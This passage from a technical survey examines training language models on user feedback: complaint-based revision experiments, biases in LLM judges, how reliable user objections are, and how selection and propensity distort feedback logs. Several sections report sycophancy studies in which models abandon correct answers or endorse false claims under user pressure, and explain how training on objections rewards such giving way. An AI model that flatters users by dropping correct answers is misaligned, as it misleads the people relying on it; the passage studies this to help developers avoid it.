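Liu and colleagues next trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers, using 20,000 conversations for each kind of training data. The control models learned from new answers to randomly chosen requests, whether or not anyone had complained. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 of the longer and harder requests in WildBench. The scores for the trained models are averages over five runs.

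| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, random requests, fresh answers (control) | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests with complaints, fresh answers | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, requests with complaints, informed answers | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, random requests, fresh answers (control) | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
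| WildChat, requests with complaints, fresh answers | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, requests with complaints, informed answers | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Models trained on the informed answers scored higher than the control in three of four cases on MT-Bench, but lower in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score was also lower than before training. Mistral's large gains over no training also appear in the control group, so they come from imitating GPT-4o-mini and not from users. Liu and colleagues argue for using feedback on the grounds that every MT-Bench difference is statistically significant, but in one of those comparisons, Mistral on LMSYS, the control scored higher.

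Choosing requests that had drawn complaints didn't reliably help either. When all the answers were newly generated, training on those requests beat training on random ones in two of four cases on MT-Bench (three, according to the paper's text) and in none on WildBench.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests, which average 499 tokens compared with 92 for MT-Bench, already spell out what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. This is plausible because their training teaches a model to give a two-sentence summary to someone who never mentioned length. Their detector's mistakes probably also added noise.

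### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison. The model always revises the existing response, and the only difference between conditions is whether it receives the feedback.

They first took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty copies of each. One copy reversed a cause and its effect, another swapped in a wrong name or number, another inverted a logical condition, and the last left out an essential detail. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database lost its condition, so it would delete every account. Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint that explained the fix. Annotators checked 64 of the faulty copies and confirmed that 92% were wrong.

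The second set contained 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) each revised every response twice, once with the complaint and once without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each revision had resolved the complaint.

| Issues resolved | Large model, no feedback | Large model, with feedback | Small model, no feedback | Small model, with feedback |
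|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86% | 96% | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

For planted errors, even a complaint that the response was wrong, with no further detail, raised the rate by about 3 points for the large model and 10 points for the small one.

The same judge then compared the two revisions of each response without seeing the complaint. On the real conversations, when the large model wrote the revisions, the judge preferred the one written without the complaint in 55% of cases and the one written with it in 33%. For the small model, the figures were 52% and 35%. Liu and colleagues had found much the same. On this evidence alone, the feedback seems to make revisions worse.

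Don-Yehiya and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the informed revision had resolved the complaint and the unaided one had not. The judge should have preferred the informed revision every time, but it did so in 34% of 215 cases for the large model and 54% of 274 for the small one. They conclude that comparisons of this kind are biased against feedback.

### Does a complaint help fix the response?

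For planted errors, it clearly does. Each error is real whatever the user thinks of it, and human annotators largely agreed with the judge about which revisions had fixed it (a kappa of 0.81). But the main version of the complaint contained the solution, so this tests whether a model can carry out a correct instruction. Even then, the small model left about a fifth of the errors in place. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports the same kind of resistance to outside feedback and rules out several explanations, including the model's confidence in its answer. A failed revision is therefore weak evidence that the user's complaint was bad.

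The results for real complaints are less convincing, because the test measures whether a revision addresses the user's complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written with access to it. If a user wanted a shorter answer, an unaided revision that corrects a factual mistake but stays long will fail. If a user wrote only "that's wrong", the judge can't tell what a correct revision would look like. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the measure as an approximation. Its agreement with a human annotator on 63 real cases was poor (kappa = 0.24). The rise from 70% to 89% shows that a model told what a user wants is more likely to provide it, but doesn't establish that the whole response got better.

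The reply also doesn't explain why the reward model in the earlier results preferred informed answers in only 48% and 44% of comparisons. That reward model was given the complaint, whereas the reply's judge compared revisions without it. The low percentages could be due to the weaker drafts behind those answers, the unreliable detector or the reward model itself.

The person who complained is best placed to judge which revision is better. A developer could show them both revisions, unlabeled and in random order, while they still need the answer, and ask which they would use. For code, the developer could run tests on both. The developer could also add a third revision, written in response to a complaint from someone else's conversation, to measure how much of the benefit comes from what the user said and how much from prompting the model to look again.

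### Can automatic judges recognize a fix?

The figures of 34% and 54% depend on the resolution test, which was used to choose the cases. Choosing cases where a noisy test passes one revision and fails the other also picks up the test's mistakes. Suppose that both revisions fix the response in 800 of 1,000 cases, only the informed one does in 100, and neither does in 100. If the test misjudges each revision 10% of the time, it will pick out 162 cases in which only the informed revision seems to have worked, but that will be true in only 81 of them. The kappa between this test and the truth would be 0.67, much better than the 0.24 that Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured on real data. Some of the judge's apparent errors were therefore probably reasonable choices.

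Planted errors give firmer evidence that the judge can overlook mistakes. In the 205 cases where the large model removed the error only in the revision it wrote with feedback, the judge preferred that revision 55% of the time, chose the faulty one 39% of the time and otherwise called a tie. Yet when the judge compared o3's original answers with copies that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original in 97% to 99% of cases, so it could evidently spot the errors when nothing else differed. Revisions written without feedback changed style more often and content less often than those written with it, so the judge may have been rewarding polished style.

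The blind spot also seems to depend on how hard the error is for the judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could have removed the error without feedback and in 72% where it had needed feedback. In a smaller trial, where a weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote the revisions, the judge chose correctly in 95% of the relevant cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe that trial as consistent with the rest, but it shows that judges can sometimes credit feedback well.

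Researchers could test the judge directly for bias toward polished answers, without user feedback. They would choose tasks with known solutions and prepare four versions of each answer: correct and plain, correct and polished, faulty and plain, and faulty and polished. If the judge prefers the polished faulty version to the plain correct one, it has the bias. Repeating the comparison with a complaint in the judge's prompt would show whether the complaint removes the bias. The tasks need known solutions because human annotators found long responses on unfamiliar subjects too difficult to compare reliably.

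### Does it teach a general lesson?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, although they expect their findings to hold in training. Their experiments on real complaints used only the ones they had classified as applying to everyone, which were about half. Liu and colleagues trained on complaints of every kind, so some of the damage they found may come from training models to apply one person's wishes to everyone.

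*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides feedback more finely, splitting each message into separate points and classifying each one. A point is a requirement if every valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, as with a factual correction. A request for an analogy from the kitchen is an optional refinement, because an answer without one could still be valid. An unrelated request for a poem is unusable because it gives no information about the earlier answer. In 15,000 examples of real feedback from WildChat, a model classified 19.4% of the points as requirements, 42.9% as refinements and 37.7% as unusable.

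The method trains the assistant's default behavior on the requirements alone. A second component checks whether a refinement suits the request and changes the answer only if it does.

| Ministral 14B, trained on real feedback | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements as default, refinements handled separately | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Both kinds trained into the default | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Requirements only | 67.3 | 64.3 |

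Keeping requirements and refinements separate worked best. But training both into the default did no worse on these benchmarks than training on the requirements alone, which had improved the original model by only 1.4 and 0.5 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence that handling refinements separately helps than that mixing them in does harm.

Li and colleagues also had an AI annotator check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, well founded, specific and possible to act on. It met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users and 50.4% of tasks with real ones. Experiments with simulated complaints, including the one with planted errors, therefore probably overstate how much a developer can gain from training on logged messages.

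The training experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because it compares rewrites that used the user's complaint with rewrites from scratch. Using the complaint gave an advantage of about six points when the judge knew the user's history. On benchmarks without a user history, the advantage shrank to 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 (35.2 to 34.7, corrected for length) and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard (51.2 to 50.0). The untrained model scored about 21 on both, so almost all of the improvement came from rewriting and filtering. The model seems to have learned more from the complaints about the kinds of people who made them than about answering well in general.

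However, LLM judges produced all of these scores, and a judge that rewards polish could miss a general gain in accuracy. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* also reports modest benchmark gains from self-distillation. Because that method has no stronger model to copy, the gains suggest that some of what the model learns from users' messages carries over to other requests.

A developer could test whether training on follow-up messages makes models better by training three copies of one model on the same requests. One copy would learn from revisions written using the user's actual complaint, one from revisions written without a complaint, and one from revisions written using a different user's complaint. The same model would write all the revisions, and the developer would apply the same filter to each set. The developer would run the experiment separately for feedback that applies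 to everyone and feedback that applies to one person, then test each copy on new requests from other people, using requests whose answers can be checked by a program or against a known solution.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran such a test over a longer period, though with simulated users. A small model attempted shopping tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate system accepted as good. It also took regular exams on tasks it had never trained on, scored by the actual outcome of each purchase. Across 97 two-week runs that used different ways of accepting attempts, the share of failures among the training examples correlated at −0.81 with the model's final performance. In one version, the system that read users' reactions mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training.

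## User objections as evidence that an answer was wrong

When a user types "that's wrong" or "are you sure?", either the assistant or the user may be mistaken. Several of the training methods above treat an objection as a sign that the answer was bad. How often that is true depends on who objects, why they object, and how often the model is right overall.

### The same objection means less from a better model

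Suppose users object to 40% of an assistant's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, 1,000 answers include 400 wrong ones, which draw 160 objections, and 600 right ones, which draw 60. The probability that an answer was wrong, given that a user objected to it, is then 160/220, or 0.73. If a newer model is right 90% of the time and users object at the same rates, they object to 40 wrong answers and 90 right ones out of 1,000, and the probability falls to 40/130, or 0.31.

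When a model's answers are 80% accurate, half of all objections are mistaken, and above that accuracy most are. A developer who found objections to be a reliable label for wrong answers on an older model, and kept using them on a more accurate one, could end up penalizing more right answers than wrong ones.

An objection multiplies the odds that an answer was wrong by the ratio of the objection rate for wrong answers to the rate for right answers, which is 4 in this example. The ratio is higher when the user has expertise or gives a reason that someone can check. All the rates in this table are invented, and the last two rows split the objections in the first row by whether the user pasted in an error message.

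| Who objects, and how | Objections to wrong answers | Objections to right answers | Probability of an error, model right 60% of the time | Probability of an error, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 40% | 10% | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Experts | 70% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Novices | 25% | 15% | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| All users, with an error message | 30% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| All users, no reason given | 10% | 9% | 0.43 | 0.11 |

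With the better model, a user saying "that's wrong" with no explanation raises the probability that the answer was wrong only from 0.10 to 0.11. An error message is much stronger evidence, though it can still mislead if the user's own setup caused it. A cited source is also stronger evidence if someone reads it.

Experts are hard to identify in a log. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right answer, and those who trusted it were less likely to. Participants who reported more familiarity did worse, apparently because they misjudged how familiar they were, so a developer can't identify the experts just by asking users.

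### How often real users are right

Few researchers have checked whether real users' objections are correct, and reliable rates for fields such as medicine, law or coding are lacking. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) comes closest, using 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the user stated a position and the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed it. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back.

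| What the assistant did | Pushback when the assistant was right | Pushback when the assistant was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 |

Both ratios are far below the 4 in the invented example. At either ratio, an objection to a model that is right 90% of the time would raise the probability of an error from 0.10 to just 0.12 or 0.16. Contradicting users had a larger effect on how often they objected than misinforming them did. Overall, users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements.

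These users had already committed to a position, so people who ask a plain question may object more accurately. The figures also leave out users who never replied, and they depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the challenges instead, the rates were 13.8% for correct challenges and 26.6% for incorrect ones, a ratio of 1.9. An "incorrect" challenge was often an unwarranted objection or refusal rather than a factual error.

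Huang also had a GPT-based simulator play the same users. It objected to 21% of correct challenges and 49% of incorrect ones. For endorsements, the figures were 16% and 58%. In 20 conversations where the simulator disputed an endorsement, it corrected the user's own claim 10 times, which none of the real users did. A training experiment that relies on simulators like this one has much better error labels than a company would get from its log.

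Programmers object far more often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents and found pushback in 45.7% of turns. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, so much of the pushback must be a normal part of the work. The study sorts pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. These categories describe what the developer wrote and don't show whether the developer was right.

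*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 coding sessions and defined a failure as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer pushes back. Under that definition, the data can't show how often pushback is justified.

Experiments offer some indirect evidence. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants moved less toward a language model's guess when it was wrong, so they could partly detect errors. But there was no evidence that they were more accurate than the model alone. Users can also keep a false belief after the assistant corrects it. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), participants rated a false statement after reading a model's response to it. Even when the response explicitly refuted the statement, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers only 43.8%. A user who still believes a false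 statement has reason to object to a correct answer.

### Models giving way under pressure

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues documented it in several assistants and linked it to training on human preferences. In the FlipFlop experiment of the same year, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged models' answers and found that the models often abandoned correct ones, and that the wording of the challenge mattered.

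Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, points out that most such studies count the right answers a model abandons but not the wrong ones it corrects. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and let the model write a reply before recording its final choice. The table shows how the maximum length of that reply affected two of the models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

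| Model and maximum reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With room to reason, the models used the challenge as a prompt to check their work, and accuracy rose. But this depends on how many answers were wrong at the start. If a is the initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, then:

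change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only when its initial accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%. If a model had the same c and k but 90% initial accuracy, its accuracy would fall by about 8 percentage points, because it would have many right answers to abandon and few wrong ones to fix. However, c and k probably change as models improve.

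Lee's test challenges every answer, but users choose which ones to question. If they object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, the 90% model gains half a point instead. With the rates Huang measured after challenges, 23.8% and 19.3%, it loses 1.3 points. Whether a model should reconsider when a user objects therefore depends on how well users distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

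In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on AI and climate information. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, at first just by disagreeing, then by posing as experts and citing made-up evidence. All 15 models abandoned correct answers, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement, though a quotation from the lead author in the same article is easy to misread as meaning eight in ten of all answers. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

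The test challenged only correct answers, so it measures the harm from pressure but can't show whether objections also help models correct wrong answers. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that the report says all 15 models gave up a significant share of their answers, but names only two of the models and gives no results by model. Illingworth then held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about three false climate claims, using the same kinds of pressure. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection, and Claude and Gemini never did. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

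Twenty-seven conversations are too few to prove much, but a larger study also suggests that newer models give in less often. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent scripted scenes to 60 models from 13 companies. In these scenes, a user insists, begs, flatters or expresses grief to get the model to retract a fact, write something it should refuse, or encourage a costly plan. Models that scored higher on a public capability index tended to give in less often, with correlations of −0.64 to −0.69.

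How often a model gives way also depends on how the objection is worded. When *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) replaced its standard wording with 12 alternatives, three small models gave way 13 to 29 percentage points less often on average, although the samples had fewer than 40 questions each. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates models that abandon an answer they have learned from models that defer because they never learned it. Simply repeating the challenge was the weakest form of pressure on all three models tested. Claims of authority were the strongest for the GPT model, which abandoned learned answers 39% and 48% of the time on two tests.

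### What training on objections teaches

If wrong answers draw four times as many objections as right ones, a developer can learn from objections by comparing how often users object to different answers to the same question. The right answer would rank higher because most users who receive it don't object. Problems arise when a developer keeps only the messages with feedback and treats each objection as an error. With the 90% model, 90 of the 130 criticized answers are correct, and a method such as KTO would make all of them less likely.

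Comparing rates doesn't help when most users share the same misconception, because then the right answer draws more objections. It also fails when the user has already taken a side. In Huang's data, users pushed back against 19.3% of correct challenges to their claims and 12.2% of incorrect endorsements. A model penalized for each objection would do better by endorsing a false claim than by correcting it. The two sets of conversations differ in topic and length, so the exact gap is uncertain, but users who dislike being contradicted will push the rates in this direction.

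The incentive to agree with the user is strongest in the reply to an objection, because by then the user has said what they believe. A user who is sure that 91 is prime may object again or leave if the assistant repeats that 91 is 7 × 13, but the dispute ends if the assistant apologizes and agrees. Training on those reactions teaches the model to give up correct answers when someone questions them, and it can learn this without getting worse at answering the original question.

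### When the log records a false repair

Suppose the assistant agrees that 91 is prime, and the user replies, "Thanks." A developer could label the correct answer negative and the wrong one positive, and create a preference pair that ranks the wrong answer higher. The log looks like one in which the user caught a real mistake and the assistant fixed it. If the assistant gives in more often after training, users have less reason to object a second time, so the developer sees fewer repeated complaints and may conclude that the model has improved.

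An assistant's apology doesn't confirm that the user was right. In Lee's test, one model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its replies to the challenge with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Developers also rarely say when a problem is fixed. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of the breakdowns in their coding sessions.

Giving way to a mistaken objection can also make the user more confident in the mistake, and so more determined to object the next time an assistant gives the correct answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even an unbiased user becomes more confident if they treat the assistant's agreement as independent evidence. In an invented example, a user is 60% sure that 91 is prime. They assume that the assistant would agree 90% of the time if this were true and 20% of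 the time if it were false. When it agrees, Bayes' rule raises their confidence to 87%. But if the assistant would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and their confidence should still be 60%.

### Checking an objection before using it

A developer can check an objection before training on it, by running the code, redoing the calculation or looking up the fact. Suppose the check confirms 90% of justified objections and 10% of mistaken ones. With the 90% model, the developer then keeps 36 of the 40 justified objections and 9 of the 90 mistaken ones, so the share of correct labels rises from 0.31 to 0.80. If the checker is a language model that defers to users and confirms 90% of the mistaken objections too, the share stays at 0.31. To guard against this, the developer can show the checker the question and both answers without revealing which one the user favors.

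Direct evidence from real objections is scarce, but one of Lee's experiments shows how much it could help to know which answers are right. Lee adjusted Qwen3-4B's activations to make it keep its answers when challenged. At one setting, it never abandoned a right answer, but its correction rate also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Using a prediction of which answers were right to decide when to apply the adjustment raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while perfect knowledge of this raised it by 6.9 points. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly found that reducing sycophancy can make models generally less responsive to context. Training a model to ignore objections is therefore a worse approach than finding out which ones are justified.

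The checker should preferably be stronger than the model that made the mistake. In the planted-error experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the corrected version of Qwen3-8B's answer in about 81% of the cases where only one version was correct. When Qwen3-8B judged the two versions itself, it picked the right one in 68% of those cases.

Another remedy is to give more weight to objections that come with a reason. In the same experiment, naming the problem without giving the solution helped the large model fix about 6 percentage points more errors than it did unaided, and the small model about 17. The benefit was roughly double that of a bare "wrong" for the large model and somewhat less than double for the small one. But every complaint in this test was justified, so the result shows only that true reasons help, and leaves open whether users who give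 reasons are more often right. The UNESCO test included fabricated evidence, and Illingworth's claim to be a scientist was enough to sway ChatGPT. A developer should therefore check reasons before giving them weight and ignore credentials that nobody can verify.

Many objections are about preferences rather than facts. If a user says that an email is too formal or that they wanted a different kind of chart, there is nothing to look up, because they are the authority on what they wanted. However, the objection may apply only to them.

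The coding failures that Tang and colleagues cataloged need different checks. In 38.3% of them, the agent violated an explicit instruction, which a developer can usually confirm by reading the earlier messages. In 17.8%, the code was faulty, which tests may confirm. In 27.0%, the agent misread what the programmer wanted, for example by building an endlessly scrolling page when they wanted numbered pages. The programmer is right about their own intention, but in 44.1% of these misreadings the request had left out something important. Labeling the agent's work as an error would then penalize a reasonable guess, when it may be more useful to teach the agent to ask first.

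## Which users and conversations supply the signal

Even a developer who checks every objection learns only from the users who objected. A response gets a label in the training set only if someone used the product, the company is allowed to train on the conversation, the user took a visible action after reading the response, and the company's software detected that action. Each condition excludes some people and tasks more than others.

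### Who uses the product

*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) checked the language of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. English accounted for 76.3% of them, although it is the language of only an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Chinese accounted for 1.8%, compared with 19.4% of internet users, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once. A commercial assistant's log would be less skewed than one from a site for AI hobbyists, but no log represents people who don't use the product. A survey in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) found that women were overrepresented among people who had never used a chatbot, and men were slightly overrepresented among the most frequent users.

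*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that, in ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, younger users concentrate on education and programming. If users react more often when programming than when asking for advice, labels based on those reactions will overrepresent younger users as well as programming.

### Whose conversations a company may use

Companies' data policies remove a large part of what remains. The table compares the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as of August 2026.

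| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats if the user allows it |
| Private modes | Excludes Temporary Chats | Excludes Incognito chats |
| Business products | Excludes them by default | Covers them in a separate policy |
| After a user turns training off | Excludes new conversations | Excludes new chats and stops using stored ones |
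| After a thumbs-up or thumbs-down | May train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out | Stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it |

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the products whose data OpenAI doesn't train on by default, including ChatGPT Enterprise, its versions for schools and healthcare, and the programming interface that other companies build on. GitHub likewise excludes data from Copilot's business customers. A lawyer's edits from an hour of correcting a contract are very informative, but if the lawyer makes them on a company account, OpenAI doesn't train on them by default. Paid work therefore enters the data mostly when people do it on personal accounts.

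The last row of the table shows a less obvious distortion. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, users who have opted out can still submit a conversation for training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. The training data from these users therefore includes only the conversations they rated, and omits their edits, regenerations and silences in all others. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, conversations flagged for safety review are also an exception to the opt-out, and Anthropic may use them to train models that enforce its rules. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning training off doesn't remove a user's data from models that have already been trained on it.

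### Who reacts, and to what

Users deliberately rate few responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 programmers using an assistant called Cider Chat for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 2% of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyzed rated conversations with Claude, warns that raters are self-selected and may rate mostly when a response is notably good or bad.

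In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 about who gives feedback. Daily users were more likely to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment, and written comments also varied by region. These associations were modest (0.15 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). Younger people were somewhat more confident about judging the system, but the kinds of feedback people gave were similar across most demographic groups. Of the 78 respondents who had never given feedback, about a third hadn't known that they could.

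Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey can't be used to estimate how common feedback is, because they recruited some participants on AI forums and asked the others about feedback during screening. More than half of the participants who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. In Cider Chat's log, only 2% of conversations included feedback. The difference between the products probably doesn't explain the whole gap, so people may overestimate how often they click.

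Liu and colleagues found more feedback in later turns of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while feedback in WildChat was spread more evenly across turns. In logs like LMSYS-Chat-1M, people who continue a long conversation supply more of the written complaints than people who give up after one exchange.

Software that detects dissatisfaction can miss complaints from some groups. In English, comparing a user's message with their previous one helps, because unhappy users often repeat a similar request. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) found that this comparison didn't help in Polish or Spanish. A company that relies on it could record fewer complaints from Polish speakers and conclude that they are happier.

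Different tasks also prompt different actions from users, as with the copying of factual answers and the uneven label ratios at Meta. A small number of reactions to one kind of task therefore doesn't show that users cared less about it.

### Dividing by the propensity

Propensity is the probability that a given user or response yields any feedback. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 responses, of which 800 satisfy the user. If 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users react, the log contains 16 positive signals and 20 negative ones. The signals are then 44% positive, although 80% of the responses satisfied the user.

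If the developer knows both propensities, dividing each count by its propensity recovers the truth. Each satisfied user who reacts stands for 50 satisfied users, so 16 / 0.02 gives 800. Each dissatisfied user who reacts stands for 10, so 20 / 0.10 gives 200. In general, with A positive and B negative signals and propensities p₊ and p₋:

estimated satisfaction = (A / p₊) / (A / p₊ + B / p₋)

A developer can use the same weights in training, counting each positive label 50 times and each negative label 10 times, so that the reward model learns from data closer to the full set of responses.

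The correction is only as accurate as the reaction rates the developer assumes. If the developer assumes that 5% of dissatisfied users react, the estimate falls to 67%. As these invented cases show, the developer can't determine from the log which figure is right.

| Satisfactory responses out of 1,000 | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react | Positive signals | Negative signals |
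|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2% | 4% | 16 | 20 |
| 800 | 2% | 10% | 16 | 20 |
| 900 | 1.8% | 20% | 16 | 20 |

All three assistants produce the same log. Ten times as much data would give 160 positive and 200 negative signals, and the same three explanations would still fit it.

Differences in how often users react are easier to correct for when they depend on something the developer can see. If people react more on a computer than on a phone, the developer can calculate the reaction rate for each device by dividing reactions by responses. But to learn how often satisfied users react, the developer would also have to count the satisfied users who did nothing, and the log doesn't record whether those users were satisfied. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Correcting for it requires information from outside the log, such as independent ratings of a random sample of responses.

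### When heavy users supply most of the labels

Even a developer who knows how likely each response is to get a reaction must still decide whose satisfaction to measure. A service might have 100 heavy users, who get 50 responses each, and 900 light users, who get two each. If heavy users react to 4% of responses and light users to 1%, heavy users supply 200 labels and light users 18, so a tenth of the users supply 92% of the labels.

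Suppose short answers win in 80% of labels from heavy users and 30% of labels from light users, for a total of 76% of all labels. Dividing by the propensities lowers this to 67%, which is correct for the average response. But if every person counts equally, the figure is 35%, and most people are better off with longer answers.

A company could reasonably choose either goal. To count people equally, it has to weight labels by user as well as by propensity. Its estimate for the 900 light users would be based on 18 labels, so a few unusual people could easily change it.

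The distortion matters only if heavy users want different things, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that what people said they wanted varied most consistently with gender, education and cultural region, and only occasionally with familiarity with language models. People with a graduate or professional degree were more likely to ask for truthfulness and less likely to ask for politeness. If they also react to responses more often, training on the resulting labels would make an assistant blunter than many other users want.

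### Learning from copies without certain negatives

ImplicitRM, a method Wang and colleagues published in March 2026, tries to estimate users' satisfaction from actions such as copying while also estimating how likely users are to take those actions. It is meant to account for the fact that users may be satisfied with a reply they don't copy, and that they are more likely to copy some kinds of reply than others. An uncopied factual answer, for example, is more likely to be bad than an uncopied chat reply.

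For each prompt and response x, one network estimates p, the probability that the user is satisfied, and another estimates t, the probability that the user is inclined to act. A copy appears in the log only when both are true. If there was no copy, the probability that the user was satisfied anyway is:

w = p × (1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

Suppose two responses each have a 0.80 probability of satisfying the user, and only satisfied users copy responses. If 70% of satisfied users copy the first response, as they might with a factual answer, the absence of a copy lowers the probability that the user was satisfied to 0.55. If only 2% copy the second, as they might with small talk, the probability stays at almost 0.80.

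ImplicitRM trains the satisfaction network with the same cross-entropy loss as a user signal model, but with w in place of the logged action:

−[ w × log p + (1 − w) × log(1 − p) ]

For copied responses, w is 1. An uncopied response counts partly as a good example and partly as a bad one. The propensity network learns the same way, using the probability that the user was inclined to act but disliked the response. At each step, the method computes these probabilities from its current estimates and holds them fixed while it updates both networks.

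Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the objective they would use if they knew whether each user was satisfied. The proof assumes that the estimated probabilities, including w, are correct. The method also assumes that a copy always signals approval and that, for a given prompt and response, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to act.

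A log of copies determines only the product p × t. If users copy a response 24% of the time, it may satisfy 80% of them, of whom 30% copy it, or it may satisfy 30%, of whom 80% copy it. The two networks have the same design and input, so the method would fit the log equally well if their roles were swapped. The objective doesn't determine which network measures satisfaction, so the proof assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved.

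Wang and colleagues simulated copying by taking three datasets with known ratings, splitting the ratings into good and bad, and hiding some of the good ones. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model predicted.

| Dataset and what its ratings measure | Uncopied treated as bad | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
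| UltraFeedback, overall quality | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but the best earlier methods already achieved more than 80% of its improvement over treating uncopied responses as bad. That improvement was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was about 0.65 higher than that simple rule's when users copied 10% of good responses, and about 0.10 higher when they copied 90%.

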